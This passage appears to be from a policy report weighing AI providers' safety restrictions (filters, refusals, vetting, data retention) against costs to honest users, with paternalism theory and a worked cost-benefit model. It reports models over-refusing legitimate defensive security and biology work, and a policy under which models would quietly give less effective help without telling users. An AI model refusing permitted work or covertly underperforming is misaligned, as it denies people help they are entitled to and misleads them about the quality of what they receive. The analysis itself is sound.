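Honest customers face other problems besides relying on one supplier. They may need help that the provider didn't plan for, or have no good way to check a result. They may also have to wait for permission or hand over private data. Most of the evidence comes from direct access with safeguards, where users have complained in public and researchers have counted refusals. I know of no similar count for result-only services.

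### Tasks outside the limits

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it added filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. When a request triggered a filter, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said at launch that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

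An average like this can hide a heavy loss for a few people. Suppose 1,000 people each use the model ten times, and the filters interrupt every session for the 40 biologists among them and none for anyone else. That is 4% of sessions, but the biologists can't use the strong model for their work at all.

The real filters came close to this in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and building better filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Even people asking about their symptoms or lab results could be switched to a weaker model. An update in August cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which left Fable 5 unsuitable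 for professional biology research. Anthropic has since introduced a vetting programme for life scientists.

A result-only service offers nothing outside its task, whereas a biologist whose question goes to a weaker model at least gets an answer. A hospital that finds a strange program running on its network needs to know what the program does and how far it has spread. A service that scans source code and returns patches can't help with that.

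### Security work that models refused

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests for AI help from the competition. All were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was much higher for some of the most urgent work.

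| Task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Tightening a system's settings against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an intrusion | 18.9% |
| Reading activity logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. Students who said they were defenders or had permission had 21.8% of their requests refused, compared with 11.6% for those who didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to distrust such statements because attackers often make them falsely. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to leave out the mention of permission, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same request differently on a second try.

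These rates probably don't describe current models, since the three models in the study date from 2024. The researchers also counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. But providers still block some honest work. Anthropic warns even vetted users that they may sometimes be refused help with security work that their tier allows.

A person can reword a request or do the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues point out that an automated defence may have neither option, and could fail silently while the system stays exposed.

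A result-only service avoids this problem for the task it performs, because the customer doesn't have to describe the work in words that might trigger a filter. But a code scan covers only one task in the table, vulnerability assessment.

### Checking and adapting the result

An engineer's complaint shows what a finished result could have given him and what it would have left out. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), ./techtipsy describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product he works on. Claude Code found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. He turned to open-weight models such as GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw, helped him fix it and checked that the fix worked.

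A service that returned only patches could have given him that line of code. It would not have let him find out whether published attack code could be adapted for use against his own services, which he also describes needing to do. For that he has to try variations and see what happens.

This is one angry user's account, and he doesn't say which Claude model he was using. Still, the refusal led him to get the help he wanted from a model that Anthropic doesn't monitor.

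Customers who receive only results can also struggle to judge them. Curl's experienced team needed several hours to check five findings. Staff who always receive finished answers may also get worse at spotting errors. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that outsiders couldn't evaluate Mythos without knowing how often it flagged sound code. Security contractors had agreed with 89% of the severity ratings they checked, but that figure doesn't give the rate of false alarms in the unfiltered output. A scanner that reports 100 flaws, 90 of them real, is far more useful than one that reports the same 90 among 1,000. A user with direct access could ask the model for its evidence or have it look for reasons a finding might be wrong.

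A customer may not know that a provider has weakened the result. The programmer Simon Willison describes an outcry over a policy under which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would give less effective help with requests about developing leading AI models, without notice to the user. Anthropic apologised and said it would make these interventions visible. Such a policy would be harder to detect in a result-only service, because the customer sees a short list of findings and has nothing to compare it with.

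### Waiting and proving who you are

When Anthropic blocks people's security work, it invites them to apply for vetting, but the engineer considered the conditions insulting. He objected to waiting days, sending a passport or identity card, and giving up any exemption from data retention, all without knowing whether he would get permission to protect his own service.

Some applications have a two-day review target, which is tolerable for planned work but slow during an attack. The target for teams that write exploits is two weeks, and Anthropic says high demand is making those reviews take longer. A small testing firm with no recognised accreditation or published discovery must have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers. A gifted tester who has just started a one-person firm would meet neither requirement.

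Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that another company, Persona, holds the identity documents and selfies, and that Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. This keeps the images off Anthropic's systems, but applicants have to trust two companies.

Approval doesn't necessarily bring general access either. A notice that one applicant received in September, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limits the permission to the uses described in the application. Anthropic can narrow or revoke the permission if the work goes beyond those uses. Vetted users may therefore not get help with a problem they didn't foresee when they applied.

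### What providers keep

By default, Anthropic keeps everything users send to and receive from Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days. Someone planning an attack can spread it over many innocent-looking requests, and a system that deletes each request immediately can't connect them. The company says that it won't train on this data and that it logs all human access to it.

Anthropic expected customers to dislike its data retention rule. It wrote in a risk report that the policy could "pose real risks to our business success", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing their data would break privacy rules.

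Users can lose more privacy with a result-only service than with direct access to a model. Someone asking a model about a flaw can choose to share ten lines of code, but a customer who wants a thorough scan has to hand over all of their code.

Providers can reduce this loss. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets companies keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Automated checks look for misuse and send warnings to the customer's staff instead of Anthropic's. CX Today's headline is overstated, though, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default retention period in November, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers. OpenAI has previewed its own system for business customers, which works without data retention.

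Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 organisations, including some of the largest American banks. An engineer with an ordinary subscription has much less influence over the terms of such a system. The system also seems better suited to catching a stolen login or a rogue employee than a dishonest company, because the company would receive the warnings about its own misuse. Anthropic's filters would still check that company's requests as they arrived.

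### Depending on a provider's choices

In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described how the two companies had begun to help decide which defenders get the most capable tools. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and the company had just extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. Security firms, which used to compete mainly on their people, data and equipment, may now also lose business because a rival got approval first.

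Anthropic and OpenAI sell security products, so some of the firms asking for access are also their competitors. The two companies may judge every application fairly, but a rejected firm can't easily tell whether they did. Anthropic's terms also let it withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Honest customers can also lose a model for reasons unrelated to their conduct, as happened in June when everyone who relied on Fable 5 lost it for more than two weeks.

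A wider worry is that people could afford every AI service on the market and still be unable to act independently. They could buy the tasks that a few companies choose to sell, but not the means to start something those companies hadn't thought of. For example, a town might pay for scans of its water system's software, yet need a provider's permission to build its own tool for detecting intruders, no matter how much it could pay.

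Open-weight models make this less of a problem at present, since the engineer could use one when Claude refused. Most uses of AI also fall outside the restricted subjects. The worry is more serious in security and biology, and would become much more serious if open-weight models fell further behind or governments restricted them.

### Protecting users from themselves and protecting others

Whether users should accept these losses depends partly on whom the limits protect. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin begins *Paternalism* (1972) with John Stuart Mill's harm principle. Mill held that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others, and that their own good is not a sufficient reason, even if it would make them happier.

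Dworkin describes paternalism as, roughly, "interference with a person's liberty for his own good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats the reason for a limit as part of what makes it paternalistic. Two providers could therefore have the same rule for different reasons, and only one might be acting paternalistically.

Pure paternalism restricts the freedom of the same people it is meant to benefit, as in a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets. Impure paternalism also restricts other people. A ban on making cigarettes, for example, would restrict manufacturers to protect smokers.

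Impure paternalism can look like protection of third parties, because both restrict one group to benefit another. Dworkin separates them by asking whether the people protected could choose to avoid the harm. Smokers can stop smoking, so a cigarette ban protects them from their own decisions. People who breathe a factory's smoke have no such choice, so a limit on pollution isn't paternalistic.

By this test, a rule against writing exploits for strangers is neither kind of paternalism. It restricts the model's users mainly to protect other organisations, which haven't chosen to be attacked. The rule also helps protect the hospital, but from people who might attack it rather than from its own choices.

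An AI service would be purely paternalistic if it refused to explain a patient's test results to him because he might worry about them. Stopping a company from offering diet advice that adult customers were free to ignore would be impurely paternalistic.

Mill's principle permits limits on misuse, but a permitted limit may still not be worth having. Most of the people a limit burdens would have harmed nobody. If a rule hinders 1,000 hospitals and stops no attacker, its good purpose doesn't justify it.

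The engineer asks why AI should need an application when he can buy a kitchen knife without one. Poison may be a closer comparison, because a buyer can do serious harm with it and be hard to trace. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale of poison, because that would make it expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses. He preferred to have sellers record the buyer's name, address and stated purpose. This is closer to an identity check with data retention than to a result-only service, so Mill might have shared the engineer's objection to being refused but still accepted the passport check.

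His principle also concerns society's power over individuals, and a company that declines to sell something usually doesn't force anyone to do anything. This argument is weaker when a few companies control the best tools or when a government orders the restriction.

A provider can also refuse because it doesn't want to take part. Teaching notes on Dworkin from Pomona College make a similar point about courts, since members of a society may not want to help enforce wicked contracts. This could justify refusing to write an exploit even when the attacker can easily get it elsewhere and the refusal would protect no one.

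### How one reason can turn into another

A provider can introduce a rule to protect others and end up using it to protect users from themselves. When Claude stopped fixing the flaw for the engineer, protecting others was a plausible reason, because Anthropic had no proof that the product was his. If he supplied that proof and the provider still refused because he might damage his own product, the refusal would be paternalistic.

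Something similar could have happened with health questions. Anthropic blocked most of biology for fear of weapons, and loosened the block when its filters improved. Another provider might find the block convenient and keep it, arguing that patients misread their results, and users would see the same refusal whether the reason was weapons or misread results.

The rule that a person must approve every patch in Claude Security is partly paternalistic, because it protects the customer from a bad patch. But it also protects other people, since a patch that broke a hospital's records system could hurt patients who had no say in using it. A warning that nobody had tested the patch would be less objectionable. Dworkin draws a similar distinction between requiring lenders to state the true interest rate, which hardly limits borrowers, and banning high-interest loans.

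Some philosophers accept limited paternalism. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson 1980) summarises Joel Feinberg's view that the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially involuntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. On that view, a provider could pause before installing a risky patch to check that the hospital's staff understood the danger. If they did, it would have to let them go ahead.

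One way economists describe paternalism makes the slide especially easy. Currie and Gahvari explain that if taxpayers are unhappy when poor people eat badly, a model can treat the bad diet as a harm to taxpayers. In one of their examples, a poor person with an income of 100 receives food worth 125. With 125 in cash instead, she would have 225 and spend 112.5 on food. She would be slightly better off with the cash, but in this model giving her food is best for society as a whole because richer people care about what she eats.

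If disapproval counted as harm, the harm principle would allow almost any restriction. A provider could claim to be protecting others when it only dislikes what a user is doing. For the distinction to be useful, the harm has to be something like a break-in or a theft, which people suffer whether or not they disapprove of it.

A company can also present a commercially motivated limit as protection. Anthropic says it blocks distillation because copies of its strongest models could spread without safeguards. This concern is reasonable, but the block also protects the company from competitors.

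If a provider says a limit is there to protect others, it should relax the limit for users who prove they own the code, or when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If no evidence of this kind would change the provider's mind, protecting others is probably not the real reason for the limit.

### Why people who give help restrict it

Currie and Gahvari conclude from their survey that paternalism and givers' concern about what recipients consume are the leading explanations for aid in kind. Self-targeting and other theories may explain particular programmes, and politics also plays a part. Americans seem especially reluctant to give families cash. About 93% of the public spending on children that Currie and Gahvari list for 2002 was in kind, including schooling.

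This conclusion is partly a judgement about what seems plausible. They complain that many theories are built with little knowledge of real programmes, while much of the empirical work accepts paternalism without further discussion.

*What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021) reports an experiment in which some participants decided which payments other people could choose. Taking money sooner meant getting less in total. When one option paid nothing that day and 15 after half a year, 31% of these participants withheld an option that paid 4 that day and 2 later. Only 15% withheld a less costly option that paid 2 that day and 9 later.

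Many participants removed the option even though they could have sent advice instead. Ambuehl and colleagues found that the participants generally believed this would help. They didn't seem to be protecting people from the temptation of immediate cash, because they intervened slightly more when all the payments were delayed.

More patient participants imposed more patience on others. Participants also wrongly assumed that other people would choose much as they would. As a result, patient and impatient participants expected their restrictions to bind about equally often, even though the patient ones set stricter limits. However, participants imposed less patience on people who said they were content with being impatient than on those who were unhappy about it.

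The experiment deliberately left out harm to third parties, so it can't explain why AI companies restrict exploits. It does suggest how they could misjudge the effect of these limits on honest users. Product designers who would be happy with a finished patch may assume that most security teams would be too. They would then underestimate how many customers need to ask a question, try a variation or keep their code private. A provider can correct this by asking customers, as Anthropic did when it consulted companies about data storage, and by counting how often the limits stop honest work.

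### When the alternative is refusal

Many of these losses look smaller if the provider would otherwise have refused to help at all. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* notes that most enterprise customers did not get Mythos in its original rollout. A company without access lost nothing when Anthropic offered it a scan in August 2026, and it could still use all its existing tools.

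This reply also answers much of the charge of paternalism. Paternalism, as Dworkin defines it, requires interfering with someone's liberty, and adding an option that people can ignore hardly does that. The reply is a good defence of offering a result-only service to people the provider would otherwise turn away, though it doesn't settle whether the provider was right to turn them away.

Supplying finished results doesn't help people who can't get the service. The engineer could have used the scan only if his employer had an Enterprise plan, and a volunteer maintaining free software is even less likely to have one.

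The comparison also changes when the provider changes its other rules. If Anthropic ended vetted security workers' direct access to Mythos and told them to use the scan, it would be taking something away from them, even though the scan hadn't changed.

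## Calculating when the restriction is worth its cost

To decide whether a restriction is worthwhile, a provider has to weigh the misuse it prevents against what honest users lose. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, because nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses of AI also hinders good ones. They break the tradeoff down into two ratios.

The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio shows how much more the restriction affects misuse than legitimate use. To get it, they divide the share of misuses that the restriction catches by the share of legitimate uses that it catches by mistake, then multiply by how much more it reduces a misuse than a legitimate use when it catches one. (One sentence in their paper defines this ratio upside down, but their equation has it this way round.)

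Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented divided by the value lost. Suppose misuse does a tenth as much harm as legitimate use does good, and a filter blocks 26% of misuses and 9% of legitimate uses. Anderljung and Hazell quote these percentages for an early OpenAI tool for spotting AI-written text. The Targetedness Ratio is about 2.9, but the product is only 0.29, so the value lost would be more than three times the harm prevented.

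A result-only service that replaces direct access for everyone affects all misusers and all honest users. Its Targetedness Ratio therefore depends only on how much more it takes from a misuser than from an honest user.

Anderljung and Hazell accept that restricting a capability is often a blunt approach, because the provider has to act before anyone knows what the user will do. They think it is more likely to be justified when later measures don't work well enough, as with nuclear weapons, which are very hard to defend against. It is also easier to justify when the possible harm is very large, or when the restriction hardly affects honest users.

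Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a drug-discovery program that two researchers altered to look for poisonous molecules instead of avoiding them. Running on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 within hours. Anderljung and Hazell suggest running such programs on the provider's servers and blocking very toxic results, with an approval process for people developing antidotes. They admit that a determined group could build its own version, but think that reducing the number of people able to do harm is still worthwhile.

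### A worked example

The calculation below adds substitution and running costs to the tradeoff. It is this report's own, and all its figures are invented.

Suppose *M* people would try to cause harm in a given year, once each, and each success does harm worth *H*. A share *s* of them can get an equivalent capability elsewhere, so the provider's choice makes no difference to them. The others succeed with probability *pd* if they have direct access and *pr* if they receive only results. The yearly benefit of supplying only results is therefore:

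Benefit = *M* × *H* × (1 − *s*) × (*pd* − *pr*)

There are also *N* honest users, who would each get value *vd* from direct access and *vr* from results. Running the result-only service costs an extra *C*, so:

Cost = *N* × (*vd* − *vr*) + *C*

| Input | Invented figure | Restriction stops paying when the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be misusers, *M* | 100 | Below 81 |
| Harm from one success, *H* | $5 million | Below $4.05 million |
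| Share with an equivalent elsewhere, *s* | 0.4 | Above 0.51 |
| Chance of success with direct access, *pd* | 0.10 | Below 0.087 |
| Chance of success with results only, *pr* | 0.03 | Above 0.043 |
| Honest users, *N* | 50,000 | Above about 63,000 |
| Loss per honest user, *vd* − *vr* | $300 | Above $380 |
| Running cost, *C* | $2 million | Above $6 million |

Of the 100 misusers, 60 cannot get an equivalent capability elsewhere. In an average year, six of those 60 would succeed with direct access, compared with 1.8 if they received only results. Preventing those 4.2 successes is worth $21 million. Honest users lose $15 million and the service costs $2 million to run, for a total of $17 million, so the restriction is worth its cost.

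If *s* rises to 0.6, the restriction can affect only 40 misusers. Its benefit falls to $14 million, and it is no longer worth its cost. The break-even value of *s* is near 0.51.

The last column of the table varies one figure at a time. The margins are narrow enough that a provider that overestimated the number of misusers by a quarter could keep a restriction that costs more than it saves.

The same figures also give Anderljung and Hazell's ratios. Suppose direct access is worth $1,000 to each honest user and results are worth $700. With direct access, legitimate use is worth $50 million and misuse does $50 million of harm, so the Value Ratio is 1. The restriction removes 42% of the harm and 30% of the value, so the Targetedness Ratio is 1.4. But the ratios leave out the running cost, so when *s* is between 0.51 and 0.57, relying on them would mean adopting a restriction that costs more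 overall than it saves.

Since downloadable models catch up within months, *s* will probably rise after a capability first appears. If it started at 0.2 and rose by 0.05 a month, the restriction would remain worthwhile for a little over six months. A provider would therefore need to repeat the calculation regularly.

### When the provider would otherwise refuse

The result is very different if the provider would otherwise offer nothing. Suppose misusers without a substitute have a 0.02 chance of success with no help. Giving them results raises that chance to 0.03, which adds 0.6 successes and $3 million of harm a year. Honest users gain $35 million ($700 each for 50,000 people). After the $2 million running cost, the service leaves people $30 million better off than refusal would.

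In this comparison, a higher *s* makes the service look better because fewer misusers gain anything from it. When *s* is 0.6, the added harm is only $2 million.

The $35 million is right only if users who are turned away get nothing. If they would otherwise use a weaker model worth $600 to them, each gains only $100 from the service. The total gain is then $5 million, which only just covers the added harm and the running cost. Good downloadable models therefore weaken the case for a result-only service in both comparisons, because attackers can use them to get round the restriction and honest users can fall back on them.

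### Rare, very large harms

Setting *H* at $5 million suits ordinary break-ins. Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025* quotes IBM's 2025 estimate that a data breach costs $4.44 million on average worldwide and $10.22 million in the United States. At the worldwide figure, the benefit of the restriction in the example still exceeds its cost, but only by about $1.6 million.

But an average over ordinary breaches may leave out the worst cases. Suppose one success in 1,000 causes a disaster costing $100 billion. This adds $100 million to the average harm, so *H* becomes $105 million. The table shows each option's yearly net gain over refusal, excluding any running costs of direct access.

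| Average harm from one success | Share with an equivalent elsewhere | Refusal | Results only | Direct access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.4 | 0 | $30 million | $26 million |
| $5 million | 0.6 | 0 | $31 million | $34 million |
| $105 million | 0.4 | 0 | −$30 million | −$454 million |
| $105 million | 0.6 | 0 | −$9 million | −$286 million |

The possibility of a disaster makes supplying results far better than direct access, even when most misusers have a substitute. But it also makes refusal better than supplying results, because even 0.6 extra successes a year are too many. When *s* is 0.4, direct access is best if the average harm is below about $4 million, refusal is best if it is above $55 million, and a result-only service is best in between. If the results gave misusers no help, a result-only service would always be better than refusal in this example, so the upper limit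 depends on how much the results help misusers.

The provider can't learn from experience whether the average harm per successful misuse is above or below $55 million. An average that high requires only a one-in-2,000 chance that a successful misuse causes the $100 billion disaster. With ten successful misuses a year, such a disaster would happen about once in 200 years.

Researchers have to estimate risks like this indirectly. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) uses a similar calculation for an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. For each level of training, he multiplies the number of people by the shares who could make a virus, would try to, and would avoid being stopped. He then multiplies the result by the chance of an epidemic and the likely number of deaths.

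In one scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who could make such a virus by ten percentage points and also helps with planning. Righetti estimates that, without new safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%. This would cause about 12,000 extra deaths a year on average, a harm valued at roughly $100 billion. Preventing 1% of this harm would be worth $1 billion, enough to outweigh a $300 loss for each of 3.3 million honest users.

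The estimate is extremely uncertain. Righetti's range for the risk with AI assistance runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the low end equals his central estimate without it. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed his work gave somewhat lower central estimates of 0.1% without AI assistance and 0.6% with it.

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% with safeguards on closed models and compulsory screening of DNA orders. The experts judged these measures together, so the survey can't show how much restricting access to AI would achieve by itself.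 The measures also included keeping the leading models closed, which would reduce substitution.

Experts can also misjudge what AI can already do. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* found that AI had matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median participant had not expected this until after 2030.

### What uplift trials can measure

Uplift trials come closest to measuring the chances of success. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 157 people, about half of them using AI, attempted three simulated attacks. Most of the differences between the two groups could have been due to chance, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by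 5 for people with technical backgrounds.

Those two figures would lead to opposite decisions in the worked example. If misusers succeed 2% of the time without help, an 18-point increase brings *pd* to 0.20 and the benefit of the restriction to $51 million. A 5-point increase brings *pd* to 0.07 and the benefit to $12 million, less than the $17 million cost. The provider would therefore need to know which kind of attacker it faces, as well as the average uplift.

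The trial also measured direct access with safeguards, not unrestricted access. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

The results soon became outdated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running models available in April 2026. Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions that required no security knowledge. The challenges had no defenders, so success against a real organisation would be less certain.

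Better models don't necessarily make a restriction more valuable, because attackers' alternatives improve too. If *pd* in the example rose from 0.10 to 0.30, the benefit would rise to $81 million. But if *s* also rose to 0.9, the benefit would be only $13.5 million, less than the restriction's cost.

Biology trials have become outdated in a similar way. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed one task from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and found that bad advice partly contributed to the trial's weak result, which could otherwise suggest that novices mainly lacked practical skill. In the AI group, 12 people had completed the task. The original analysis counted 56 who had requested the right materials, but laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could work. The success rate at the practical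 stage was therefore up to 41%, rather than 21%.

Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A provider that used the 2025 trial's result would probably set *pd* too low.

Uplift also differs between subjects. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people with limited training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The study confirmed a material improvement from AI only for radiological attacks. The provider therefore needs a separate estimate for each subject it restricts.

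These trials compare participants who have direct access to AI with participants who have no help from AI. None of them measures *pr*, the chance of success with results only. A trial could measure it by randomly assigning participants to no AI, direct access or finished results only. In a software security trial, researchers might give the last group patches and ask them to turn the patches into attacks on a test system.

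Such a trial should also measure what honest users gain, because *vr* might be higher than *vd* for some of them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. A hospital whose staff aren't good at instructing a model might therefore get a better patch from a provider that runs the model for them.

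Harm doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the success rate in a trial. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in laboratory success with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Someone who can complete the laboratory work may still lack the intent to cause harm, the materials or a way to avoid being caught.

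### The inputs nobody has measured well

The number of misusers and the harm they do are much harder to estimate than their chances of success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk by multiplying the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per attack. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change these figures for a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

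Their approach can also account for AI increasing the number of attackers, *M*, which the worked example keeps fixed. Suppose direct access would lead another 50 people to attack, and 60% of them could not get equivalent capability elsewhere. Withholding access would prevent three more successful attacks a year and add $15 million to the benefit.

Evidence on the other inputs is incomplete. Comparisons of open and closed models help estimate *s*, but test scores don't show how many attackers would switch. Refusal counts show how often safeguards interrupt honest work, but not how much loss each interruption causes. A provider could ask customers how large a discount they would want for giving up direct access, or offer different prices and see what they choose.

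The calculation could also start from the known costs and work backwards. If the restriction costs $17 million a year and a typical break-in does $5 million of harm, the restriction has to prevent at least 3.4 break-ins a year to be worth its cost. Security staff may find it easier to judge whether that is plausible than to estimate how many people would misuse the model.
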